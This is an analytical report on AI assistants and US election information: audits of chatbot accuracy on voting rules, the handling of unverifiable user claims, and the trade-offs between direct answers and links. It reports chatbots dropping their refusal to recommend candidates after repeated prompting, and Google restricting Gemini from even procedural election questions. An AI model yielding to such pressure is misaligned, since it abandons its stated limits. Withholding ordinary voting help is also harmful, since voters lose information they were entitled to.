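The clerk and the teacher are harder cases because their stated purposes are good and the assistant can't verify them. Someone trying to mislead voters would hide the fact that the polling place hasn't moved and write, "I work for the county clerk. Please draft a notice that Precinct 4 now votes at the high school." An honest employee might write the same thing.

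One approach is to ignore what users claim about who they are and judge only the output. The 2025 Model Spec did this in an example where a 41-year-old father of two asked the model to change his mind about a political candidate. The model could give him general arguments but couldn't tailor its persuasion to him, because then anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. Judging only the output also treats users who make the same request alike, which makes an assistant's behavior easier to test.

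This approach fails the clerk. If a pipe bursts on election morning, the clerk may need the notice before anyone has updated the county website. The notice would then look false when the assistant checked it, because its information was new. A strict output test would block the correction voters needed. A looser test that allowed any plausible notice would also allow the deceiver's.

Judging a requested text alone also fails a teacher who asks for a flyer with a false election date so that a civics class can learn to spot the deception. The flyer is false and looks official, so the assistant would refuse, and the students would lose a lesson that might protect them from a real attempt to mislead voters.

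The other approach, which OpenAI generally favored in 2025, is to weigh what the user says about the purpose. The model was supposed to assume good intentions when a request was unclear, refuse when the user indicated an illicit purpose, and never ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a broader reason for restraint, which is that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level."

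This approach also has practical reasons behind it. Many people who say they work for a clerk or teach civics are telling the truth, and an assistant that suspects them all will be of little use to schools and election offices. But anyone can claim such a job, and if the assistant relied on that claim, deceivers would soon learn which job title gets them the notice they want.

Good intentions also don't make the output safe. An employee in a real clerk's office can type last year's address, and Harford County's election board had to clarify its own ballot instructions. A teacher's convincing flyer can cause trouble if a student photographs it and posts it without explaining that it was for a lesson.

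The assistant can use the teacher's stated purpose to make the flyer safer. It could invent a county, use an impossible date such as February 30, and add notes to the flyer explaining each trick. The flyer would still work for a lesson but would be of very little use to someone hoping to mislead voters. The 2025 Model Spec handled a request for an example of extremist propaganda similarly. The acceptable response quoted one line, labeled it as propaganda and explained why it was harmful.

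If the teacher insists on an unannotated flyer with a real county's seal and a believable date, the assistant should refuse to make it. The class can learn from the annotated version, so the extra realism adds much more risk than educational value.

No redesign works as well for the clerk, because the real notice has to be convincing. The assistant can still ask for details that would improve the draft, such as which precinct has moved, when the change takes effect and what number voters can call, which is different from asking whether the user is honest. It should also say plainly if it cannot confirm the new address, and it should look up the county's official phone number and website and include them. Although a deceiver could delete those details, an honest employee would want them.

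Better evidence has to come from outside the conversation. A county could run its own assistant through an account verified by the AI company, with access limited to election staff. The operator's instructions could then establish that notices come from the clerk's office, so the assistant need not rely on an unsupported claim. Lingo Telecom accepted similar duties to verify some of its customers after the fake Biden calls.

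If the requester has no verified account, how much the assistant helps should depend on how much it would add to what the requester could do alone. Anyone can write a two-sentence notice, so refusing to draft one would barely slow a deceiver but could delay an honest employee. The assistant should draft the notice if nothing else suggests deception, and say what it could not confirm. A recording in the clerk's cloned voice, or thousands of messages ready to send, would help a deceiver much more, and an unverified claim isn't enough to justify providing either.

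## How accurate assistants are about voting rules

In 2026, several groups tested how often assistants correctly answer questions about voting rules, such as registration deadlines. Their published failure rates range from 0% to 90%, mostly because the groups asked different questions and defined failure differently.

### Detailed questions about ten states

De la Fuente and colleagues ran the most detailed of these tests in mid-June 2026. They asked six models 15 voter questions about each of ten states, in English and in Spanish. About half the questions were similar for every state, such as "Can someone else return my ballot for me in Ohio?" The rest dealt with a state's own procedures or recent changes to them. Current and former election officials helped check that voters really ask these questions.

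The researchers tested the default free model from each of six developers: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. They reached five of them through a developer interface, with web search available and the location set to the state in question. Meta offered no comparable interface, so they entered the questions into its chatbot by hand.

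Before scoring the responses, the researchers used official sources to write a full answer to each question, including deadlines, exceptions and pending changes. A language model then flagged possible faults in the responses, and seven analysts assigned the codes. In English, 71% of answers were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate in some other way. Based on these codes, the study's headline findings are that 29% of answers fell short and 12% could mislead a voter.

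The 12% figure probably understates the share of answers that could cause someone to lose their vote. It includes only the outdated and inaccurate answers, but the coding rules defined an incomplete answer as one where "a voter following it could hit a failure," such as a missed deadline or a rejected ballot. Some of the omissions were less serious than that, so the true share lies somewhere between 12% and 29%.

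GPT-5.5 answered 89% of the English questions accurately and completely, Gemini 84%, and the other four models between 61% and 66%. Each score is based on 150 answers, so chance could move a result of 64% by seven or eight points in either direction. The top two models' lead is too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain the differences among the other four.

The better answers also tended to cost more, from 1.7 cents each for DeepSeek to 17.5 cents for GPT-5.5. De la Fuente and colleagues conclude that voters who don't pay for premium models are more likely to get poor guidance, but their test doesn't show this, because GPT-5.5 was one of the free defaults.

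Results also varied by state. In Georgia, 7% of answers were outdated or inaccurate, compared with 28% in Ohio. The models' scores for Ohio ranged from 30% to 83%, which suggests that the correct rules were available but some models failed to find or apply them. The researchers had picked the ten states partly because their rules had changed or were in dispute, so assistants would probably do better nationwide.

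The models did much better with leading questions that contained false or misleading claims, for example about noncitizens voting. In English, they refuted 91% of these claims and affirmed about 1%. De la Fuente and colleagues say this result agrees with research by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. Fact-checkers have covered many of these claims at length, but few articles explain what happens to an Ohio voter who forgot to update an address.

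Scoring these answers can also be difficult. Five of the six models failed to refute a question about "ballot harvesting," or collecting other people's ballots, in North Carolina. But one of the two such questions about the state began with a real case of illegal harvesting, in its 9th Congressional District in 2018.

### Simple questions and missing links

The States United Democracy Center asked the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Google's AI search simpler questions, such as how to register in a state and when its general election is. In the fall of 2025, it collected 497 responses about six states and found a factual error in 6.9% of Google's and 8.2% of ChatGPT's. In January and February 2026, it collected 402 more and found no errors.

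Changes in the test may explain part of that improvement. The first round had three questions and covered six states, while the second had more questions but covered only three states. Google also switched from written answers to links during the second round. All 79 responses collected through a signed-in Google account, and many of those from a private browser window, contained nine words of text and a list of websites but no voting rules, so they couldn't misstate any.

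ChatGPT did write full answers in the second round, so its score is more meaningful. But States United recorded omissions separately from errors. When asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its lists, and those lists still counted as accurate because the people on them were real candidates. Arizona accounted for many of the omissions, because at least nine people had entered its race for governor and others could still file.

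States United also checked whether responses mentioned the state's official election website. ChatGPT mentioned it in 39.4% of its responses. It did so 88.2% of the time when asked about the nearest polling place, which it could not identify without the voter's address, and 33.6% of the time for all other questions. A response might therefore explain registration correctly without telling the voter where to register.

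### The October study for Innovating for the Public Good

The largest audit covered seven products during the general election campaign. The consulting firm Dewey Square Group carried it out for Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit founded by Page Gardner. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) summarize the second of three planned reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. By late October, the researchers had collected 151,872 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode.

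The questions concerned 63 close races for the House, the Senate and governor. The researchers took them word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which reflect what people commonly type. Most were about candidates or likely winners, but some were about voting rules.

In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate about a stated fact. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. Across all subjects, 5.1% of answers had a clear factual error. These products seem to do worse on voting rules than on other subjects, although the 13.9% and 5.1% figures use slightly different definitions.

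The overall error rate of 13.9% is a poor description of any single product, because three-quarters of the clear errors came from two of them, Claude and Copilot. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If every product answered the same number of questions, the four products other than Claude and Copilot must have averaged about 7%.

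Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) recounts the NPR story by McQue that publicized these figures. When the researchers asked about Michigan's 4th Congressional District, for example, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman objected that the researchers had done part of their work through the developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. In response, Innovating for the Public Good reported that a comparison had found Claude's answers there similar to those on the website.

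Anthropic's objection has some merit. Claude's consumer app has its own default instructions, and its election banner sends users to an independent voter-information service. But a banner does not correct a wrong date in the answer below it. The nonprofit's reply addresses the answers, although it would be more convincing if the researchers published both sets of answers for others to compare.

Timing may also have lowered Claude's accuracy in the October results. On October 17, EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) reported that Claude would begin using state-based information later that month to answer questions about polling places and identification. Some of the October sample may predate that change. But Claude also did much worse than ChatGPT in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's June test, which used different questions and graders.

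### Why Forum AI's failure rate is 90%

Forum AI, a company that uses experts to judge AI answers, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. The answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time," according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

According to Denník Štandard's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*, an answer could fail by getting a fact wrong, showing a clear partisan lean, or citing an outlet controlled by a foreign state. An answer with every date correct would still fail if it clearly favored one party. Bias and poor sources are real problems, but they are different from factual errors that could send a voter to the wrong polling place.

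Nearly 36% of the election answers contained at least one factual error. That figure is closer to what the other audits measured, but the questions covered election news in general. A mistake about a candidate's record, for example, matters less to someone who only wants to know when the polls close.

Some commentary on the study has blurred this distinction. The newsletter Anchor Change, whose author is one of Forum AI's experts, said that many voters use AI to check facts and that the tools get it wrong "nearly every time." Forum AI itself found that they got a fact wrong about one time in three.

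### Comparing the numbers

| Audit | Products | Access and search | What counted as an error | Omissions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Default models from six developers | Developer interface with search available; Meta's chatbot by hand | Outdated rules, inaccurate claims, or a conditional outcome presented as automatic | Counted separately | 12% outdated or inaccurate; 29% with omissions included (English) |
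| States United, January and February 2026 | ChatGPT and Google AI search | Consumer products, with web links in the responses | Any checkable claim that was incorrect | Counted separately | 0% with errors; 88.9% of ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor incomplete |
| Innovating for the Public Good, October 2026 | Seven chatbots and search features | Partly developer interface; about ten citations per answer | An outdated or inaccurate stated fact | Not in the 13.9% | 13.9% of voting-logistics answers; 5.9% could mislead |
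| Forum AI, published May 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok | Answers cited news sources | Factual error, partisan lean or foreign state media | Not one of the three failures | 90% of election answers failed; nearly 36% had a factual error |

The two studies that asked detailed questions about voting rules found similar error rates when omissions are excluded, 12% in June and 13.9% in October. The June study's 29% figure is higher because it includes omissions. The similarity is partly luck, since the products, states and months were different, but it makes a rate of roughly one wrong answer in eight believable for questions of this kind.

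The 12% and the 5.9% are based on different standards, though both supposedly describe answers that could mislead a voter. De la Fuente and colleagues counted every outdated or inaccurate answer, while the October researchers counted only errors that could lead to a specific failure, such as a missed deadline. The October standard is more useful for deciding which errors to fix first.

States United's 0% is compatible with both. A model can give the right date for the general election and still be wrong about how long an Arizona voter has to fix a signature. The result for ChatGPT suggests that basic questions have become fairly safe to ask, at least in the three states tested.

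Results from 2024 are now useful mainly as history. That January, AI Democracy Projects (2024) had election officials and other experts rate answers from five models. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that a majority of raters judged about half the answers inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2 generated the false claim that Californians could vote by text message, the same falsehood that Douglass Mackey had spread in 2016. The testers also used developer interfaces, which Fortune (2024) noted is not exactly how people use chatbots on their phones or computers.

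### English and Spanish

Every model in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test did worse in Spanish. Overall, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% to 55%. GPT-5.5 fell only seven points, to 82%, but DeepSeek fell to 40% and Muse Spark to 38%. The share of outdated or inaccurate answers rose from 12% to 18%.

Omissions accounted for about 64% of the decline. A Spanish-speaking voter often got the right basic answer without the deadline or exception needed to act on it. When the researchers asked whether people could vote by mail in a given state, 77% of English answers were complete, compared with 42% of Spanish ones, even though the Spanish answers weren't shorter. Some Spanish answers were also confusing because the model had translated election terms literally and mixed up polling places with county election offices.

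Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner found that in Arizona, Nevada and Texas, 32% of the responses to voting questions in Spanish were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Only 15% of the official sources cited in the Spanish answers were pages in Spanish, so a voter who followed a link to check an answer would usually have to read the rule in English.

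De la Fuente and colleagues recommend that developers treat the language gap as a separate problem, because the models often seem to have the missing information but leave it out. Developers can test for this by checking whether the Spanish answer contains every fact in the English one.

### Kinds of error and what they cost the voter

Four types of error recur in these audits: outdated dates and rules, information for the wrong jurisdiction, missing steps and bad sources. Models also sometimes invent a rule or leave out the conditions of a real one.

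| Type | Example | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Stale date or rule | Muse Spark gave August 4 for Arizona's primary, which had moved to July 21 | The voter arrives two weeks after the election |
| Wrong jurisdiction | ChatGPT gave the wrong congressional district for an address in Georgia | The voter studies a race that is not on the ballot |
| Missing step | Models left out the option of a provisional ballot for voters without identification | The voter goes home without voting |
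| Invented or oversimplified rule | Models suggested that anyone may return another voter's ballot | In some states, the person who helps could face criminal penalties |
| Bad source | AI answers about 15 races drew on a pollster that had fabricated data | The voter gets a false idea of who is ahead |

Models sometimes give an outdated year for the election itself. DeepSeek described 2025 as the current election cycle in 36 responses, an error that should have been easy to catch because the questions were about a 2026 federal election. An outdated signature deadline is harder to notice because nothing in the answer looks wrong.

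Wrong-jurisdiction errors do the most damage in longer tasks. Schaul and Duncan collected 3,000 AI-made voter guides for a Washington Post investigation. To make one, a chatbot has to identify a person's districts before it can list any races. If it gets the district wrong, accurate descriptions of the candidates are no help. The same error in an answer about polling places is worse, because the person may go to a location where officials can't count the whole ballot.

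Missing steps are easy to underrate because each sentence in the answer is true. For example, an answer might correctly tell voters to bring identification but omit that many states offer a provisional ballot to those who forget it. Officials set that ballot aside until they can confirm that the voter is eligible.

Bad sources matter mainly because they can lead assistants to wrong answers. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) described how a firm called Wedgewood Polls got fabricated surveys into major polling averages, and from there into AI answers, before admitting the fabrication on October 20. On voting rules, though, the kind of source a model cited was a poor predictor of its accuracy. In the June test, government pages made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and only 38% of Gemini's, yet those were the two most accurate models.

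As with mail-ballot deadlines, an answer that is stricter than the real rule usually does less harm than one that is looser, but a stricter answer can still keep someone from voting. A Minnesota voter who thinks the old witness rule for absentee ballots still applies may waste an afternoon looking for a notary, and some voters will give up.

It also matters whether the voter can recover from the error. Michigan lets people register in person at a clerk's office through Election Day, so someone who trusted the late deadlines Claude gave could still have voted if they learned of that option in time. In a state without same-day registration, the same mistake would have kept them from voting. Muse Spark twice said Election Day was November 4, an error that would leave someone who planned to vote in person that day with no remedy in any state.

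An evaluator can combine these questions into a short scale. Errors that could lose a vote without remedy, or expose someone to prosecution, belong at the top. Errors that a voter could fix with another trip or phone call belong in the middle, and errors that don't affect what the voter does can go at the bottom.

### Designing an accuracy audit

Evaluators should write the answer key before they read any answers, and they should date it, because a rule that was correct in May may be wrong by July. For each question, the key should list the facts that an adequate answer must contain. An answer about when to mail a ballot, for example, might need the deadline, whether a postmark is enough and how many days to allow for delivery. Without such a list, graders will decide what counts as an omission after they have read the answers, and may expect more of some products than of others.

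The accuracy an audit reports depends largely on which questions it asks. Auditors can use autocomplete suggestions to find what people commonly ask, and election officials can tell them which rules voters often get wrong. A good audit would use both sources and report the results separately, since averaging easy and hard questions makes it difficult to tell how accurate assistants are on either. An audit meant to describe the whole country also needs to include states whose rules have been stable.

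Evaluators should record the date, the model, the location and whether search was on. If they collect thousands of answers through a developer interface, they should also ask the consumer app a random subset of the questions on the same day and publish both sets of answers. This comparison would have settled most of the argument over Claude.

Testers need to ask each question several times, because a model can answer correctly once and wrongly the next time. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question once per language, which gave them 30 answers for each model in each state. With so few answers, a score of 50% could be off by as much as 18 points by chance. Rewording the questions would also help, because models often missed a Utah rule unless someone asked about it directly.

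Auditors should also decide beforehand how to count non-answers. A product that refuses every question or shows only links makes no factual errors, so if the audit counted only errors, a company could improve its score by helping fewer people. The audit should therefore report the share of questions answered correctly and completely, the share answered wrongly, and the share not answered.

At least two people should grade each answer without knowing which product wrote it, and the audit should report how often they disagreed. A language model can do a first pass, but it may not be accurate enough to measure rare errors. In the June study, a model graded the responses to false claims, and a manual check of 5% of them found that it was between 92% and 100% accurate. At the low end of that range, the model would be wrong 8% of the time, which is too often to reliably measure a problem that affects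 6% of answers.

Real conversations also continue past the first question. In NPR's own test, described by Bot Mutiny, all five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates, but four gave lists after two or three prompts, some of which mentioned that the user was in a hurry. OpenAI objected that most voters don't use ChatGPT this way. That may be true of requests for endorsements, but many people asking where to vote on Election Day really are in a hurry. An audit should include a few follow-up questions that voters would ask, such as what to do if they have already missed the deadline.

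One round of testing isn't enough. The June 2026 results may have been out of date by the fall, when some of the products had more election data. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, argue for continuing checks so that policymakers and the public can understand how AI affects politics. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) shows that researchers can follow models through a whole campaign season.

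Evaluators should test assistants most in the last days before an election. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai in a sample week were about elections and voting. On Election Day the share was more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Evaluators who find a wrong deadline in those last days should report it to the company and the election office the same day, because a report published in December would be too late to help the people who asked.

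## Answering a voting question: memory, search, official data or a link

When someone asks for a voter registration deadline, an assistant can answer from its training data, search the web, look up the date in a maintained database, or give a link without a date. Assistants from the largest AI companies mostly gave links in 2024, but by the 2026 midterms they mostly gave answers.

### From links to answers, 2024 to 2026

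In December 2023, Google announced that it would restrict the election questions its Gemini chatbot answered in the United States. The following March it extended the restriction to elections around the world. When people asked about the presidential race, Gemini replied "I'm still learning how to answer this question" and suggested Google Search, according to AllSides' *Google restricts AI chatbot Gemini from answering queries on global elections* (2024). CoinGeek's *Got election queries for Gemini* reported that people who asked a procedural question, how to register, got the same reply. Google later applied similar limits to other products, including the AI Overviews above its search results. Google's reasoning, according to Tom's Guide's *Google just made a major change to its AI search engine*, was that AI can make mistakes and that voters depend on Google for current information.

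OpenAI and Anthropic also sent voters to outside websites. ChatGPT directed people who asked where or how to vote to CanIVote.org, a site run by the National Association of Secretaries of State. OpenAI (2024) counted about 1 million such responses in the month before the election, but did not report how many people followed the link. Claude directed Americans to TurboVote, a service from the nonprofit Democracy Works that helps people register, check their registration and find out how to vote.

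By the fall of 2026, ChatGPT included Democracy Works' data in its answers, with links to official sources. Claude answered voting questions itself and showed a TurboVote banner beside the answer. Google moved more gradually. In June, Bernard found that Gemini and Google's AI Mode answered election questions, while default Google Search still withheld AI text. On September 9, Richardson announced in *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (2026) that Google was adding registration deadlines and polling places to AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini. The information would reach Search first and the Gemini app "soon," according to Democracy Works' *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026).

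### Answering from memory

A model that answers from memory produces the deadline its training makes most likely. This is fast and needs no outside service, but the model may not have learned the date and may output a guess without marking it as one.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions on a broad range of topics and measures how often they guess. Its measure is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it did not answer correctly. In November 2026, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Three weeks earlier, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

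These figures are shares of the questions a model missed, not of all its answers. Out of every 100 questions, Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 correctly and missed 42, giving a wrong answer to about 5 of those and declining the rest. A model with the same number of correct answers that guessed as often as GPT-6.2 Astra would have given about 25 wrong answers. GPT-6.2 Astra answered more questions correctly than Carbon, so an operator can't assume that the model with the most correct answers is the safest one to ask about a deadline.

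The questions were not about voting, and a low guessing rate would not protect voters from every error. For example, a model that learned Arizona's old primary date could give voters the wrong date without guessing.

When France called a snap election in the summer of 2024, Claude could not give the right dates because its newest training data was from April. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) describes the fix, which was to state the model's cutoff date in its system instructions and in a banner. Voters who see the banner know that some answers may be out of date, but they can't tell whether a particular answer is.

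Memory works better for explaining things that rarely change, such as what a provisional ballot is. Even then, a simple answer can miss exceptions that matter to some voters. Democracy Works' *Integrating Election Data into Generative AI Tools* cites chatbots that say Americans must be 18 to vote. Some states let 17-year-olds vote in certain elections, and a 17-year-old who believed the chatbot might not try to vote.

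### Answering from a web search

When search is available, the model first decides whether to use it. It then writes a query, chooses among the results, reads the pages and writes an answer. An error at any of these steps can give the voter the wrong date.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic tested how often Claude searches the web when asked about the midterms. It wrote more than 200 questions on subjects including candidates, voting procedures and election dates, and asked each in three versions. Claude Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched 95% of the time. Anthropic concluded that Claude consistently directed people asking about the midterms to up-to-date information.

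That conclusion goes further than the test. Anthropic counted whether Claude searched, not whether it found the right page or gave the right answer. In the June study by de la Fuente and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 had search available and still answered fewer than two-thirds of the English questions accurately and completely. A high trigger rate matters because a model that doesn't search has to rely on memory, but the model must also choose the right page, read it correctly and apply the rule to the voter. If each of those steps succeeded 95% of the time, like the search, only about 81% of the answers would get through all four steps without a failure.

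Models often choose weak sources. The States United Democracy Center classified 3,481 links that ChatGPT and Google's AI search gave in response to election questions in early 2026. Of these, 41.5% went to state and local government pages, 12.3% to Wikipedia, and 7.6% to sites such as Reddit and YouTube, where both election offices and people spreading rumors post.

An assistant can cite a good source and still give an answer that the source doesn't support. States United also cites a New York Times study in which Google's AI Overviews cited pages that did not support their answers between 37% and 56% of the time, depending on the model. The study used general questions rather than election questions, but voters would be exposed to the same kind of error. A model could link to a county's page on mail ballots and still give the deadline for requesting a ballot when the voter had asked about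 returning one.

Citations can make readers less likely to look for such mistakes, even though they are meant to help readers catch them. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes a large experiment in which adding links and citations increased people's trust in AI search results, even when the citations were wrong or invented. A voter who sees a .gov link below a deadline in an answer may reasonably take it as proof that someone has checked the date.

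An operator can limit searches to election offices' websites, which excludes Reddit and small voter-guide sites, but the model can still open last year's page or apply the wrong county's rule.

### Answering from official data

With a maintained data service, the assistant sends a structured request, such as one for the registration deadlines for a given state and election, and gets back the dates as separate items, so it doesn't have to find them in a page of text.

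Democracy Works supplies much of this data. Through its Voting Information Project, it works with state and local officials to collect the locations of Election Day polling places, early voting sites and drop-off sites. When an emergency on Election Day forces a polling place to move or stay open late, Democracy Works sends out the change. Democracy Works' *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* (2026) describes three ways AI companies use its data. Some answer voters directly, some point them to a page such as TurboVote, and some give dates in the answer and send voters to a page for the next steps.

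The data doesn't cover every election. The set OpenAI uses includes jurisdictions of more than 5,000 people, according to Democracy Works (2026). A resident of a village of 2,000 could get the right date for the midterms but find nothing about a vote for the village board. The assistant should then say that it has no date and link to the local clerk, because a guess from memory would look the same as a date from the database.

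An assistant can also mishandle correct data. Democracy Works tells developers not to store the data it provides for long, because the stored copy goes out of date. It also tells them not to have a model paraphrase the data, because rewording can change the meaning, for example from "received by" to "postmarked by." The model should explain the rule but keep the original wording of the dates and conditions.

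That advice is harder to follow in other languages. OpenAI offers the Democracy Works information in ChatGPT "across languages," so it has to be translated. A developer could have a person check a fixed translation of each phrase, such as "must arrive by," and let the software fill in only the date. TurboVote is now available in more than 20 languages, so an assistant can also link to a version the voter can read.

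A wrong deadline in Democracy Works' data could appear in ChatGPT, in Google's products and on the page that Claude's banner links to, and a voter who compared them would find that they agreed. Some voters may also distrust Democracy Works. The conservative outlet The Daily Wire's *AI giants turn to George Soros funded nonprofit for election information* objects to the companies' choice of supplier on political grounds. A link to the state's election office helps with both problems, because the voter can check the date without trusting Democracy Works.

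Some evidence suggests that voters like assistants built on curated data. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 campaign. Some used an AI voter guide that drew on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election encyclopedia, and others used their preferred source. People who used the guide rated it accurate and trustworthy, and they reported a stronger intention to vote than the comparison group. The experiment provides little evidence about whether such a guide gets deadlines right, because people can rate an answer as accurate without knowing whether it is, and the guide mainly helped them choose candidates.

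### Giving only a link

A reply that contains only a link leaves the voter to find the answer, and the quality of these replies varies a good deal. CanIVote.org asks for a state and sends the voter to the right office. The lists that Google's AI search began showing in February 2026 had an average of 9.6 links, more than twice as many as its written answers had cited, but didn't explain which to use. The written answers had at least mentioned the state's election site 55.6% of the time.

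Even a good link helps only if people follow it. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked a source cited in an AI Overview in about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an AI Overview. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for the kind of question, although this type of study can't prove that AI Overviews caused it.

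People say they click more often than that. In an Ipsos survey in Britain, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response, compared with 34% for AI Overviews and 37% for AI Mode (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). Almost 40% of daily AI Mode users ended their search at the answer, compared with about a quarter of people who used it once a month.

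Actual clicks in ChatGPT may be far rarer. MarTech's *Almost no one is clicking on ChatGPT links* describes a leaked OpenAI file in which one of the best-performing pages appeared 610,775 times and received 4,238 clicks, or 0.69%. The page belonged to a publisher rather than an election office.

Most of these figures come from cases where the user already had an answer. A voter who gets only a link has more reason to click it. The 15% rate for search pages without an AI summary is a closer comparison. So is an estimate in UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* that up to 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a website. Someone who wants to register before a deadline is probably more determined than the average person searching Google, but it is hard to say by how much. OpenAI evidently tracks clicks, so it could show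 how often people follow official election links by publishing the rate.

Link-only replies are also harder for some voters to use. A Spanish speaker may follow a link and find the rule only in English. A blind voter who could hear a deadline from a voice assistant in one sentence might instead have to search a badly designed county website with a screen reader. A voter with limited use of their hands may find each extra page tiring. States United recommends official sites but acknowledges that their quality varies. Companies should test link-only replies with these voters before using them for everyone.

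### When a link is better than an answer

The best argument for giving only a link is that voters who get no date know they still need one, while voters who get a wrong date have no reason to keep looking. This is consistent with the browsing data, in which people ended their session on 26% of pages with an AI Overview and 16% of pages without one. A link also stays correct when the rule changes, provided the office updates its page, and it sends voters to the people who will decide whether their registration counts.

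Those who favor direct answers reply that many voters never reach the office's page. The United States has about 10,000 election jurisdictions, and it isn't always obvious which website to use. Democracy Works argues that voters may give up at every added click. It has an interest in that conclusion because it supplies data for direct answers, but the browsing data supports the argument. A voter who abandons the search may rely on what a relative remembers from the last election.

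An assistant can give the date and the link together, as ChatGPT now does. That is better than giving the date alone, but few people check the sources beside an answer, so they will catch only a small share of errors and the date itself has to be right. An assistant should therefore answer if it has current official data and usually just give the link if it doesn't. Democracy Works similarly advises developers who can't yet use its data to send voters straight to TurboVote.

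### An illustrative calculation

A rough calculation can show how much it matters whether voters follow the link. It compares how many of 100,000 people asking a voting question would end up with a wrong date or another false belief that could make them lose their vote.

Suppose direct answers mislead 5.9% of voters, the share of voting answers in the October audit that could have misled someone. Suppose also that everyone who follows an official link finds the correct rule, and that 20% of those who don't follow it rely on something false, such as a misremembered deadline. The 20% is a guess, and the result is sensitive to it.

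| Share of voters who follow the link | Misled with link only | Misled with a direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 17,000 | 5,900 |
| 32% | 13,600 | 5,900 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 5,900 |
| 70.5% | 5,900 | 5,900 |
| 90% | 2,000 | 5,900 |

Giving voters a link misleads fewer people than answering directly only if more than 70.5% of voters follow the link. This break-even rate changes with the assumptions. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the share misled by direct answers to the share misled among people who ignore the link, which here is 1 − 0.059 ÷ 0.20 = 0.705.

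If official data cut the error rate of direct answers to 1%, links would be better only if more than 95% of voters followed them. At an error rate of 12%, links would be better if more than 40% of voters followed them, which a well-designed link might achieve. If direct answers misled more than 20% of voters, links would be better even if nobody followed them.

The guess about how many voters who ignore the link rely on something false matters just as much. If only 10% did, the break-even rate in the first example would fall from 70.5% to 41%. The calculation also leaves out voters who don't click, never learn the date and don't register. Counting them would strengthen the case for direct answers.

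Including a link with the direct answer would change little if voters clicked as rarely as people in the browsing study did. If 1% of voters checked the source and corrected their mistake, the number misled would fall from 5,900 to 5,841. If 26% did, as ChatGPT users in the British survey said they would, it would fall to about 4,400.

### A registration deadline, worked through

Suppose that on October 15, 2026, someone asks, "When is the last day to register to vote?" The assistant should ask which state the person lives in, because the answer depends on it. It shouldn't rely on the device's location, because the user may be traveling or a student away from home. The same reply can link to CanIVote.org, so that someone who leaves the conversation can still look up the deadline.

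Imagine that the user names a state with the following rules, which are invented for this example. Online registration closes on October 19. Mailed forms must arrive by the same day, and people can register in person through Election Day. A good answer might read:

> The deadline for the November 3 general election depends on how you register. You can register **online** until 11:59 p.m. on Monday, October 19. If you register **by mail**, your form must arrive at the county election office by the same day. A postmark is not enough, so a form mailed today could be late. You can register **in person** at the county election office until 8 p.m. on Tuesday, November 3, and you will need to bring proof of your address. These dates come from the state election office's registration page, which was updated October 12 and which I checked today. On that page, you can also register or see whether you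 are already registered at your current address.

The last paragraph would link directly to the registration page, because a voter sent to the state's home page would have to search again. The answer names the election, since a state may hold a local vote with a different deadline the same month. It also gives the date the office last updated the page, which shows how old the information is, and the date the assistant checked it, which shows that the assistant didn't use a stored copy. If the page doesn't give an update date, the assistant should say only when it checked.

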